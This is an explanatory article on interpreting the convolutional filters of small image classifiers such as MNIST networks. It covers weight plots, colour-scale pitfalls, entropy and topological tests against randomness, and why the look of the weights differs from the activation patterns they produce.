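# Interpreting the convolutional filters of small image classifiers, and the risk of over-reading the pictures

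## Filters, small networks and what it means to interpret them

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that classifies images by passing them through layers of filters, which are small arrays of numbers. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts those numbers until the model's answers mostly agree with the labels people have given a set of example images. Because nobody writes the filters by hand, nobody knows beforehand what a given filter will respond to. Interpreting a filter means working out, after training, what in an image makes it respond and how that response affects the model's answer.

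A small network for handwritten digits may have 32 filters in its first layer, each a 5×5 grid of numbers. All 32 fit on a page as small grey pictures, which makes them look easy to interpret. People tend to call the ones that resemble edges detectors and the ones that resemble smudges noise. Whether either name is right depends on what the filter does to an image, which you can work out on paper with simple arithmetic.

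### One convolution by hand

A filter with three identical rows, (−1, 0, 1), covers a 3×3 patch of an image in which 0 is black and 1 is white. Its output is the sum of its nine numbers (its weights), each multiplied by the pixel beneath it. If the columns of the patch are 0, 0 and 1, each row contributes (−1×0) + (0×0) + (1×1) = 1, and the total is 3. The mirror-image patch, with columns 1, 0 and 0, gives −3. On a uniform patch of grey g, each row contributes −g + 0 + g, and the total is 0. The output is therefore positive where brightness rises from left to right, negative where it falls, and zero on flat areas.

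Different patches can give a response of 3, though. The middle column has zero weight, so columns of 0, 1 and 1 also give 3, as does any other choice of middle column. The white column on the right may be the border of a broad white area or a line one pixel wide. A single white pixel in that column gives 1, the same as a full-height edge with a third of the contrast. Even with weights this simple, "vertical edge detector" is shorthand for a filter that responds to all of these patterns.

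Convolution repeats the sum at every position of the filter on the image and writes the results into a grid. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, does this with a filter of two weights, (1, −1), on a white image with a black band down the middle. The grid has 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else. With the image on its side, every entry is 0. The chapter then trains a new filter, starting from random weights, on the original image and its grid. After ten steps, one version of the code arrives at (1.04, −0.93). This is a rare case in which a learned filter can be compared with a correct answer, because the grid it was trained on came from a known filter.

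According to the same chapter, deep learning uses the term "convolution" for the sliding sum just described, which mathematicians call cross-correlation. Strict convolution flips the filter left to right and top to bottom before multiplying. A network trained with strict convolution would learn flipped weights and produce the same outputs. A plot of the example filter would then show rows of (1, 0, −1), and a viewer would get the direction of the edge backwards.

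### A network small enough to draw

Networks of this size are usually trained and tested on three collections of small images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels, in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) introduced a replacement with the same image size, format and split, but with ten kinds of clothing and accessories instead of digits. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, including airplane, cat, frog and truck.

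*Writing a PyTorch module*, a lecture from Fleuret's deep-learning course, describes the following network for MNIST. The last column, which follows from the layer sizes, gives the area of the image that can affect a single output value.

| Step | Output | Learned numbers | Area of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 × 28 × 28 | none | 1 × 1 |
| First convolution, 32 filters of 5 × 5 | 32 × 24 × 24 | 832 | 5 × 5 |
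| Max-pooling over 3 × 3 blocks, then ReLU | 32 × 8 × 8 | none | 7 × 7 |
| Second convolution, 64 filters of 32 × 5 × 5 | 64 × 4 × 4 | 51,264 | 19 × 19 |
| Max-pooling over 2 × 2 blocks, then ReLU | 64 × 2 × 2 | none | 22 × 22 |
| Fully connected layer, then ReLU | 200 | 51,400 | whole image |
| Fully connected layer | 10 | 2,010 | whole image |

A 5×5 filter fits into a 28×28 image at 24×24 positions, so each of the 32 filters produces a 24×24 grid of responses, called its activation map. Here, a "unit" is one output channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer. A first-layer unit has 25 weights and a bias, a constant it adds to every response. It applies the same 26 numbers at all 576 positions.

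ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero. This removes the −3 from the hand-worked example, so a network that must detect edges in both directions needs a second filter with the signs reversed. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each block. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), shows this on a 4×4 grid with the rows (1, 1, 2, 4), (5, 6, 7, 8), (3, 2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 4). Pooling over 2×2 blocks leaves the rows (6, 8) and (3, 4). A small shift of the image often leaves the maximum unchanged, but pooling discards the exact position of the response.

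The second convolution works like the first, except that its input is 32 activation maps instead of one image. Each filter has a separate 5×5 slice for every map, or 800 weights in all. Drawing the whole layer takes 2,048 small pictures, each showing weights on a first-layer filter's responses rather than on pixels. In *Looking at parameters*, Fleuret finds it reasonable to view filters as images in the first layer, but much less so in later layers. Viewing only the first layer leaves out more than 99% of the network's learned parameters, since that layer holds just 832 of the 105,506.

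Each neuron in the fully connected layers has its own weight for every number in the layer before it, instead of a small filter that slides across the input. Each of the last ten neurons gives a score for one digit, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest score.

The area of influence in the table is called the receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a formula for its width. The width is 1 plus a term for each layer up to the unit in question: the width of the filter or pooling block minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. (The stride is the number of positions a filter or block moves at each step.) For a second-layer unit of the example network, the width is 1 + 4 + 2 + (4 × 3) = 19. The pixels in this 19×19 area do not all count equally. A given first-layer filter covers a corner pixel at only one position,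 but covers a pixel in the middle at 25. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) found that in deep networks influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve, so the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

### Small networks and the large ones behind the methods

The network is small enough that nobody has to choose which units to show. It has 96 convolutional units and 210 fully connected ones, and a patient person can look at all of them, which removes the suspicion that someone picked the pretty ones. Retraining is also quick. By Fleuret's count, one image takes about 1.3 million multiplications, so one pass through the training set takes about 80 billion, a light job for an ordinary laptop. A researcher can train twenty copies from different random starts to see whether a filter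 reappears, and keep an untrained copy as a control. *Fashion-MNIST* attributes MNIST's popularity to this speed, and adds that switching to the clothing images means changing one web address in the code.

The best-known methods for picturing what a unit responds to come from work on large networks trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. This work dates from the years when convolutional networks dominated computer vision, which Li and colleagues put at roughly 2012 to 2020, before transformers, a different kind of network, took over. AlexNet, the 2012 model that started this period, has some 60 million learned numbers and sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

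Results from such a model may not apply to a digit classifier. A first-layer filter in AlexNet covers 11×11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights, enough for several stripes or a patch of colour contrast. A 5×5 grey filter has 25 weights. Layers with the same number can also cover very different shares of the image. By the receptive-field formula, a second-layer unit in AlexNet covers 51×51 pixels of a 224×224 photograph, about 5 per cent of its area, while a second-layer unit in the example network covers 46 per cent of the digit image. Li and colleagues say that deeper layers tend to learn larger structures such as eyes and letters, but their illustration comes from the sixth convolutional layer of an ImageNet model, and the example network has only two.

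### Four claims about a filter

Someone who points at a plotted filter and calls it an edge detector may be making any of four claims. They need different evidence.

1. *The weights have structure.* The numbers form a pattern that a random draw would seldom produce. The evidence is a comparison with random filters of the same size, and no image has to go through the network.
2. *The unit responds selectively.* Its activation is high when a certain pattern is in the image and low when the pattern is absent. The evidence is a record of responses to many images, and these must include images without the pattern, since a unit that responds to edges and just as strongly to everything else is not selective for edges.
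3. *A picture shows what the unit responds to.* The picture may be a plot of the weights, a set of dataset images, or a synthetic image that an algorithm has altered step by step to raise the unit's response (activation maximisation). The evidence is prediction: people who have seen the picture should be able to tell which new images will excite the unit. The picture should also differ from what the same method produces on a network with random weights.
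4. *The network uses the unit for its decision.* The evidence is intervention. One replaces the unit's activation with some other value (ablation) and checks whether the class scores change.

A filter can have orderly weights without responding to anything, and the reverse is also possible. If the hand-worked filter has a bias of −4, its largest possible response to pixels between 0 and 1 is 3 − 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The filter therefore never responds, even though its weights are orderly. A filter with nine random weights has no such structure, but some patches will still give a much higher sum than others, and the unit will respond to those every time they occur.

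A unit can detect a feature without the network using it. A first-layer unit in the example network affects the answer only through the 1,600 second-layer weights that multiply its activation map. If all of those weights were zero, removing the unit would not change how the network classifies any digit, even if the unit detected edges perfectly.

Teaching material often moves from one kind of claim to another, usually harmlessly. In *Looking at parameters*, Fleuret annotates a first-layer filter of AlexNet with "This filter detects a dark spot in the top right corner". That is a claim about responses, but the evidence shown is a plot of weights. In a first layer the inference is fairly well supported, because the response is just a weighted sum of the pixels. But the plot doesn't show how often such spots occur in photographs, or whether something more common excites the filter as much. He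 also writes that the 32 first-layer filters of a network trained on MNIST look like edges in different orientations, "reasonable structures for digit classification". They may well be, but that is a claim about what is useful for the decision, which no plot of the weights can settle.

### Three meanings of "noise"

The opposite verdict, that a filter is "just noise", is no clearer. It can mean that the test applied to the weights doesn't distinguish them from random numbers, and training may have left them close to their random starting values. A more sensitive test could overturn that result.

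It can also mean that the viewer has no name for what the unit responds to. A second-layer unit combines 32 activation maps over an area of 19×19 pixels, and it might respond reliably to a stroke that bends left above an empty space. There is no ordinary word for that pattern, and the 32 slices of the filter would look like a jumble on the page, but recorded activations would still show the response.

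A pattern in the picture may also come from the method that made the picture. Plotting software commonly stretches each filter's weights to run from black to white, so a filter whose weights are all within 0.001 of zero can look as bold as one with weights of 0.5. Activation maximisation can add speckle. Smooth interpolation can add shapes that look meaningful, because it turns 25 hard squares into soft blobs and stripes. Running the same procedure on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights helps to catch these effects, because training cannot have caused a pattern that also appears there.

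In practice, a filter can match one of these meanings but not another. The weights of a filter left at its random starting values are noise, but the filter always gives the same response to the same patch, and training can fit the later layers to use that response.

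## Plotting the weights and testing them against random numbers

The claim that a filter's weights have structure is the easiest one to check. You plot the weights, then check whether random numbers would look much the same. The choices you make in both steps can change the answer.

### Drawing the first layer

Each weight in the example network's 32 filters can be drawn as a square block of one colour, say 20×20 screen pixels. Each 5×5 filter then fills 100×100 pixels, and all 32 fit into four rows of eight with gaps between them. Turning off interpolation keeps the edges of the blocks hard.

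The next choice is which colour stands for zero. If the software paints each filter's smallest weight black and its largest white, zero has no fixed colour. A 3×3 filter with three rows of (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) then looks exactly like the edge filter with rows of (−1, 0, 1), dark on the left, grey in the middle and light on the right. But the first filter's response to a plain white patch is 3.6, twice its response to a patch with white only in the right-hand column, while the edge filter's response to plain white is 0. The first filter mostly detects brightness, which the picture doesn't show.

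A two-colour scale with white fixed at zero prevents the mistake by showing the sign of each weight. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) draw learned filters this way, in blue and red, in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"*. On such a scale, the brightness filter is all one colour. You can also check by dividing the sum of the weights by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 0 for the edge filter and 1 for the brightness filter.

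Lindeberg and colleagues regard a filter's scale and its base level (a constant added to all its weights) as inessential, since later weights and biases can compensate for both. That may hold in the large networks they study, but it is doubtful for a filter that works directly on pixels. Adding 0.4 to every weight adds 0.4 times the patch's total brightness to the response, and a constant bias can't cancel this because the brightness changes from patch to patch.

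The last choice is whether the filters share one colour range. Separate ranges make weak filters look as bold as strong ones. A shared range shows very weak filters as blank, but it can also hide the pattern in filters that matter. If the largest weight in the layer is 2, 256 shades cover the range from −2 to 2, and a filter with weights between −0.1 and 0.1 gets about 13 neighbouring shades, which most viewers would see as a uniform square.

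Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) scale the weights both ways in *CNN Filter DB*, a study of more than 1.4 billion trained 3×3 filters. To show how filters change with depth in a ResNet-18 (a network with 18 layers) trained on CIFAR-10, they set each layer's colour range by its largest absolute weight. To study shapes regardless of strength, they divide each filter by its own largest absolute weight. For a small network, it is sensible to draw the layer both ways and print the largest absolute weight under each filter.

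Colour images bring a further ambiguity. A first-layer filter for CIFAR-10 has separate weights for red, green and blue, which you can draw as three grey pictures or combine into one colour picture. Fleuret does both for AlexNet, and reads one of the combined pictures as a diagonal red strip on blue. Suppose one filter has weights of 0.5 for red and 0 for green and blue everywhere, and another has 0 for red and −0.5 for green and blue. If you stretch each filter's weights to the full colour range, both pictures are pure red. Yet the first filter's response rises with the amount of red light, while the second gives its highest response, 0, to any patch without green and blue, whether black or red. You can see the difference if you draw the three channels separately and use the same grey for zero in each.

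Whether Fleuret is right to see edges in his 32 MNIST filters also depends on the colour scale. The filters are 5×5 and come from a LeNet, an early type of convolutional network. If light and dark stand for positive and negative weights of similar total size, "edge" describes the weights fairly. If zero is near black, the same greys are mostly positive weights, so the filters detect brightness and give more weight to one side.

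### Why second-layer filters do not make pictures

The 32 slices of a second-layer filter show weights on activation maps, not on pixels. A light square in slice 17 means the unit's response rises when first-layer filter 17 responds at that position. You can't interpret the square visually unless you know what filter 17 responds to.

The order of the slices is also arbitrary. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, point out that first-layer weights always refer to pixels, whereas the weights of every later layer refer to whatever units the previous layer learned. If you retrain the network from a different random start, slice 17 belongs to a different filter in the previous layer. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the main directions of the second-layer weights did not match between two copies until Guth and Ménard used recorded activations to rotate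 one copy's channels onto the other's. You can therefore learn very little by comparing second-layer drawings from two training runs side by side.

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) made the stack smaller for units in InceptionV1, a large ImageNet network. They compressed a unit's many input channels into three groups with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of numbers as a sum of a few non-negative patterns, and drew the groups in red, green and blue. They recommend the result as a quick check that the unit has learned some spatial structure, but concede that it shows little about what the weights do in the network. To show that, they put each slice next to a synthetic image of the unit that feeds it. This makes the drawing readable, but any mistake in the synthetic image carries over into the reading of the weights.

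Multiplying two layers' weights together and drawing the product on pixels can be misleading, because the product leaves out the ReLU between the layers. Suppose one first-layer filter has rows of (−1, 0, 1), another has rows of (1, 0, −1), and a second-layer unit adds their outputs at the same position. Because ReLU sets each filter's negative outputs to zero, the unit responds to vertical edges of either direction. But the product of the weights is (−1, 0, 1) + (1, 0, −1) = (0, 0, 0), so the picture is blank even though the unit detects edges. Voss and colleagues found the same cancellation in InceptionV1. One of its units detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture whichever side the fine texture is on, but the multiplied weights make it look as if texture features two layers back have no effect on it.

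### A numerical test for randomness

You can't tell from pictures how often random numbers would have looked as orderly. Gavrikov and Keuper give a test for a whole layer of 3×3 filters. They count each slice as a separate filter, so a layer with 32 inputs and 64 outputs has 2,048 filters.

1. Write each filter as a row of nine numbers, and stack the n rows into a table.
2. Subtract the average filter from every row.
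3. Apply principal component analysis. It finds nine 3×3 patterns, called components, from which every filter can be rebuilt, and orders them by how much the filters vary along each.
4. Divide the variance along each component by the total. This gives nine shares, a₁ to a₉, that add up to 1.
5. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ aᵢ log₁₀ aᵢ.

If the filters vary equally in all nine directions, each direction accounts for 1/9 of the variance and H = log₁₀ 9, about 0.954. Random weights come close to this value when there are enough of them. If two components share all the variance equally, H is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. If every filter is a scaled copy of one pattern, H is 0.

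A handful of random filters never spreads perfectly evenly, so the cutoff has to depend on n. Gavrikov and Keuper drew sets of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2²¹ filters from a normal distribution, 1,000 times for each size, and noted the lowest entropy at each size. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these minima:

T_H(n) = 1.26 / (1 + e^(−0.89 × (log₂ n − 2.30))) − 0.31

They call a layer random if its H is above T_H(n). For 32 filters, log₂ n is 5, the exponent is −0.89 × 2.70 = −2.40, and the threshold is 1.26/1.09 − 0.31, or about 0.85. The table, calculated from the formula, shows how the threshold changes with n. Its last column gives the share of variance one component must have for the layer to fall below the threshold, if the other eight split the rest equally. In a flat spectrum, each of the nine components has 11 per cent.

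| 3×3 filters | Where such a number occurs | T_H | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | first layer, 16 grey filters | 0.72 | 53% |
| 32 | first layer, 32 grey filters | 0.85 | 38% |
| 64 | first layer, 64 grey filters | 0.90 | 29% |
| 192 | first layer, 64 colour filters | 0.94 | 20% |
| 2,048 | second layer, 32 inputs and 64 outputs | 0.95 | 16% |

The test therefore has little power on a small first layer. Suppose training has left one component with 25 per cent of the variance, which gives an H of 0.92. That is clear evidence of structure among 2,048 filters, but it counts as random among 32, because chance alone can produce a spectrum at least as uneven. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that H becomes informative only when the number of filters is much larger than nine. Their threshold is also strict. They fitted the curve to the lowest of 1,000 random results, so only about one random layer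 in a thousand would fall below it. Someone with 32 filters could reasonably use the lowest 5 per cent instead.

The constants are also valid only for 3×3 filters. A 5×5 filter has 25 components, so a flat spectrum gives log₁₀ 25, or about 1.40, and testing the example network requires repeating the simulation with random 5×5 filters. A formula that Guth and Ménard apply to another kind of weight gives an idea of what to expect. They treat a component as noise unless its variance exceeds (1 + √γ)² times that of the random starting weights, where γ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. With 25 dimensions, the cutoff is about 3.5 times the starting variance for 32 filters, but only about 1.2 times for 2,048 slices.

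A layer's entropy, H, measures how evenly its filters spread over the possible directions. It also doesn't show whether any single filter has "structure" in the usual sense. Suppose each filter in a layer has a single non-zero weight, with all nine positions equally common and as many weights of +1 as of −1. Every filter is orderly, but the spectrum is flat, H is 0.954, and the test classifies the layer as random. A layer made by multiplying one filter of random numbers by 2,048 different constants has an H of 0, although nobody would see a pattern in any of the pictures.

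Gavrikov and Keuper found that the discriminators in their collection, which are networks trained to tell real images from generated ones, had filter distributions close to those of random starting weights. They suggest this is because successful training leaves a discriminator unable to tell the two kinds of image apart. Since trained filters can look random in this test, a high H doesn't prove that a network is untrained.

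### Random, redundant and near-zero filters

People use "noise" or "dead" for several conditions that call for different checks. In a *random* filter, each weight is independent of its neighbours. *Redundant* filters may each show a clear pattern, but they repeat the same one at different strengths, so a few could replace the rest. A *near-zero* filter produces almost no output, whatever its pattern.

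A high H suggests random filters, and a low H suggests redundant ones. Gavrikov and Keuper measure near-zero filters separately with the sparsity S, the share of a layer's filters whose weights all lie within a small cutoff of zero. S averaged 0.12 over all layers in their collection, but 56.5 per cent of layers had an S below 0.01 and 9.9 per cent had one above 0.5. They found no sensible general threshold for S, or for the H below which filters count as redundant, and advise setting both case by case.

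They also say that near-zero filters carry no vital information and can be removed. That is usually a good guess, but small weights alone don't establish it, because large weights later in the network can compensate. If a filter's outputs are a thousandth of the usual size and the next layer multiplies them by a thousand, the filter matters as much as any other. Judging whether a filter can be removed therefore requires checking the weights that follow it.

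Gavrikov and Keuper trained standard designs, including AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, on small images to study what happens when a network has more capacity than its task needs. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 had many more near-zero filters than ImageNet classifiers did, and the proportion rose with depth. Entropy fell with depth in every group of classifiers, but it fell faster in these networks and came close to 0 in the deeper layers, which held little more than rescaled copies of the same filters. The same designs, trained with the same settings, degenerated less on CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes.

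These networks are much deeper than the example network. Even the smallest ResNet trained in the paper has nine layers, and the paper attributes the degeneration to surplus capacity. A network with two convolutional layers has less surplus capacity, so the result is a reason to measure S and H in a small network, but it doesn't predict their values.

Gavrikov and Keuper also retrained networks on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. They compared the distribution of filters along each component, using a divergence that is 0 for identical distributions and gives more weight to components with more variance. The divergence stayed below 0.00053 for ResNet-9 but reached 0.026, about fifty times higher, for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. Because the divergence compares whole populations of filters, a low value doesn't mean that a particular filter in one network has a close match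 in another, let alone in the same position.

### Circles of edges

Another way to compare filters with noise is to look at the shape they form as a group. In *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) trained 100 small networks on MNIST, each with 64 first-layer filters of 3×3, to about 99 per cent accuracy. Each filter is nine numbers, so the 6,400 filters together form a cloud of points in nine dimensions. The researchers subtracted each filter's mean and then scaled all the filters to the same magnitude. They kept the 1,920 points (30 per cent) in the most crowded regions, judged by each point's distance to its 200th nearest neighbour.

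They then used persistent homology, which links points closer than a set distance, gradually increases that distance, and records the distances at which loops appear and fill in. Each loop gets a bar spanning those two distances. Researchers treat long bars as real features of the data's shape and usually dismiss short ones as noise. The first-layer filters gave one long bar, which corresponded to a circle of edge filters. Rotating an edge through 360 degrees takes it through every orientation and back to its start, so edge filters at all orientations lie on a circle. The circle also appeared with other layer widths and in networks with a single convolutional layer, but it was very weak in the second layer of the MNIST networks.

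The results on CIFAR-10 were less clear. Once well trained, networks that learned from grey versions of the photographs had five clusters but no significant circle in their first layer, though their second layer did have a circle. For networks trained in colour, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found a first-layer circle when they kept the densest 14 per cent of filters, and three intersecting circles when they kept 35 per cent. The shape therefore depends partly on how many filters the analyst discards.

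Two features of the method limit what you can learn from the circle about an individual filter. First, subtracting the mean and rescaling moves the brightness filter (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) to exactly the same point as the edge filter (−1, 0, 1), and makes near-zero filters the same size as strong ones. Second, the circle describes only the crowded regions. The MNIST experiment left 70 per cent of the filters out of its final analysis, so it supports no conclusions about them. The method also needs many filters. The 192 first-layer slices of VGG16, a large ImageNet network, were too few to show any significant shape, so one network's 32 filters would be far too few.

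The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes the work as one of the early explorations of its kind, and reports that networks generalised better when the observed shapes were built into them. But in *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026) object that the original evidence came from reading bars by eye at a moment in training chosen afterwards, with no rule for telling a real loop from sampling noise. To address this, they compute the entropy of the bar lengths, much as H is the entropy of the variance shares. The bar-length entropy is high when many bars have similar lengths and low when one or two dominate.

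They retrained the MNIST design 100 times and examined the filters every 100 steps. In the first layer, many comparable bars gave way to one dominant bar by about step 500. A second loop joined it from step 6,000, when accuracy had already reached 99 per cent. On colour CIFAR-10, the corresponding change came only at about step 11,100. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson had seen a circle there at step 300 that broke up by step 500 and came back at 1,500. Because they were looking at Mapper graphs, which summarise a cloud of points as linked clusters, the two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, but they show how much the date depends on the method.

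The new criterion still depends partly on human judgement. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues discard all bars below a length that they set separately for each layer, and they choose the maximum number of dominant loops after inspecting the results. In the second layer of the MNIST networks, the bars were most concentrated in the first 500 steps and spread out as accuracy improved. A loop that is clearest so early may come from initial learning, or from the starting weights and the selection of crowded regions. Running the same analysis on random filters would help to distinguish these explanations.

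### Eight recurring shapes in larger networks

Work on much larger networks has gone further and reduced the filters to a short list of shapes. Lindeberg and colleagues describe how Babaiee and others did this for ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, an ImageNet network with 7×7 depthwise filters. In depthwise convolution, each filter is applied to only one input channel, and a separate step mixes the channels. Babaiee's group compressed each trained filter to a single number with an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short code) and generated candidate shapes from a range of such numbers. They then replaced every filter in the network with the closest candidate, allowing changes of scale and base level, and removed the least important candidates one at a time. Accuracy stayed stable until eight candidates were left.

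Of the eight "master key filters", four are slightly off-centre differences between neighbouring positions, two are broader centred edges (one horizontal and one vertical), one is a smooth blob, and one sharpens. Lindeberg and colleagues wrote formulas for all eight, based on Gaussian blurs and their derivatives. A reduced ConvNeXt that used only the formula-based filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one with filters trained from scratch. This is stronger evidence than visual resemblance because it tests the idealised shapes in a working network. But the list ignores differences in scale and base level, and it comes from a network with a separate channel-mixing step that combines the eight shapes. A small classifier with ordinary 5×5 filters has no such step, so there is little reason to expect its filters to fit neatly into the same eight types.

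Guth and Ménard trained VGG networks on small images, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32×32 pixels, and computed the principal components of the filters in each layer. The components looked much the same on all three datasets, and in full-size ImageNet networks with 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 filters. The first layer, the only one that people can draw as pictures, had different components from all later layers. Training on ImageNet with randomly assigned labels produced slightly distorted versions of the same components. A network can therefore develop orderly weights from the statistics of the images alone, without learning anything true about what the images show.

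## What the look of the weights does and does not show

A filter's weight on a pixel gives only the change in the response when that pixel gets brighter and all the others stay the same. In real images the others rarely stay the same, and a filter may need a large weight on a pixel that contains nothing of interest. So even when the weights are orderly, a light bar in the plot does not necessarily mean that the unit detects a light bar in the image.

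### Weights that only cancel something

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained this problem to brain researchers, who often read the weights of a classifier as a map of brain activity. Their smallest example has two measurement channels, which could just as well be two pixels. Pixel 1 contains a signal s plus a distractor d, and pixel 2 contains only the distractor:

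x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

In a photograph, s might be a faint mark on pixel 1, and d the general lighting, which brightens both pixels equally. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The signal appears only in pixel 1, and the filter has a weight on pixel 2 to subtract the lighting. In a plot, though, these weights appear as one light square and one dark square of equal strength, and a viewer would probably say that the filter detects a light pixel beside a dark one.

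A pixel that is useless on its own can even have the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have different averages in channel 1 (1.5 and −1.5) and the same average in channel 2, while the noise in the two channels is correlated. Linear discriminant analysis, which is the best possible classifier for these data, gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, with the same sign. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone, and 0.92 for the weighted sum. The sum does better because channel 2 removes some of the noise from channel 1.

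Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, applied the two-channel example to neural networks and found that the direction of the weights depends mostly on the distractor. Suppose the lighting affects pixel 2 twice as strongly, so that x₂ = 2d. The weights must now be (1, −0.5) to cancel it, and the plot changes although the signal is still only in pixel 1. Suppose instead that the lighting is equal again but the signal also appears in pixel 2 at half strength, so that x₂ = 0.5s + d. The right weights are then (2, −2), which look exactly like (1, −1) once the plotting software has rescaled them, so the plot stays the same although the signal has spread to another pixel.

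The weights do resemble the signal in one case, when the only disturbance is noise that is equally strong in every pixel and independent between pixels. No choice of weights can cancel such noise, and Kindermans and colleagues point out that the smallest weights that recover the signal then lie in the same direction as the signal. Whether a plot of the weights is a fair picture of the signal therefore depends on the images, and can't be judged from the plot alone.

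### From the weights to the pattern

A viewer usually wants to know how strongly each pixel reflects the unit's output. Haufe and colleagues call this the activation pattern, or pattern for short. You can derive it from the weights and the images in a few steps.

1. Write the unit's output, before any ReLU, as a weighted sum of the pixels: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … (The bias doesn't affect the covariances below, so it can be left out.)
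2. Write each pixel as a multiple of the output plus a remainder: xᵢ = aᵢy + rᵢ. The multiples aᵢ form the pattern.
3. Require the remainder to be uncorrelated with y, so that aᵢy accounts for everything in the pixel that rises and falls in proportion to the output.
4. Take the covariance of both sides with y. The remainder drops out, which leaves Cov(xᵢ, y) = aᵢ Var(y).
5. Because y is itself a weighted sum of pixels, Cov(xᵢ, y) is the sum of Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) × wⱼ over all pixels j.

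If C is the table of covariances between pixels, the result is

a = C w / Var(y)

In words, the pattern is the covariance of the pixels times the weights, divided by the variance of the output.

To check this on the two-pixel case, let s and d be independent, with Var(s) = 1 and Var(d) = 4. Then Var(x₁) = 1 + 4 = 5 and Var(x₂) = 4, and the covariance of the two pixels is 4, because they share only d. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives 5 − 4 = 1 for pixel 1 and 4 − 4 = 0 for pixel 2. The output is s, which has a variance of 1, so dividing by that variance gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in pixel 1 alone.

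Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar brightness, so covariances matter for almost any filter on real images. The table below shows four filters of three weights each, assuming that every pixel has a variance of 1 and that the correlation is 0.9 between neighbours and 0.81 between pixels two apart.

| Weights | Pattern | What tends to accompany a high response |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 1) | (−0.50, 0, 0.50) | dark on the left, light on the right |
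| (0, 1, −1) | (0.45, 0.50, −0.50) | two light pixels, then a dark one |
| (−1, 2, −1) | (−0.02, 0.48, −0.02) | a light middle with average sides |
| (0.7, −0.4, 0.5) | (1.24, 1.13, 1.17) | a patch that is light all over |

For the edge filter in the first row, the weights and the pattern have the same shape, so the usual reading is right. The second filter gives the left pixel zero weight, but that pixel is usually light when the response is high because it tends to match its neighbour. The dark sides of the third filter mostly subtract the surrounding brightness, although the filter looks like a detector for a light line between two dark ones. The unit in the last row mainly follows the overall brightness of the patch, even though its weights alternate in sign and look like noise.

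A pixel's weight tells you exactly how changing that pixel alone affects the response, but the pattern is a better guide to what real patches look like when the response is high. As the second filter illustrates, though, a pixel can be prominent in the pattern without affecting the response at all, merely because it varies together with pixels that do.

### How large the difference can be

Haufe and colleagues compared classifier weights with the true signal in a simulation with 64 channels on an 8×8 grid, about the size of a very small image. The signal appeared as two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor also had two blobs, one overlapping the signal in the upper left and one in the upper right. The signal made up 10 per cent of the data, the distractor 60 per cent, and random noise the rest. The researchers trained classifiers on 100 such datasets.

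The weights from ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true signal and looked nothing like it. After conversion to patterns, the correlations for all the classifiers were between 0.96 and 0.99. The weights also had a large blob in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. It recurred across repetitions, and Haufe and colleagues note that it would have been significant in a statistical test. A feature of the weights can therefore be strong, reproducible and statistically significant, and still mark a place where the network measures something only in order to subtract it.

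Cleaner-looking weights don't solve the problem. People often train with a penalty on large weights, or one that pushes most weights to zero, which makes the plots smoother or simpler. In the simulation, the first penalty raised the weights' correlation with the true signal to 0.76 and the second raised it to 0.65, both still far below the correlation for the patterns. Haufe and colleagues explain that a filter with few non-zero weights may extract a signal spread over many channels, and one with many may extract a signal from a single channel.

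Researchers who decode brain recordings still make the conversion for this reason. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity and uses only the size of the resulting values, because their sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as which class counts as positive.

These examples all involve a single weighted sum. Kindermans and colleagues tested a deep network, VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers. For each unit, they assumed that the signal lay in a certain direction, subtracted that part of the input, and tried to predict the unit's output from what was left. If the direction captures the signal, the remainder should be useless for prediction. The direction of the weights did reasonably well in the first layer, so those filters do resemble their patterns to some extent. In the higher layers it was hardly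 better than a random direction. The patterns did better throughout, but Kindermans and colleagues derived them from the same criterion, so the drop in the weights' score after the first layer is more informative.

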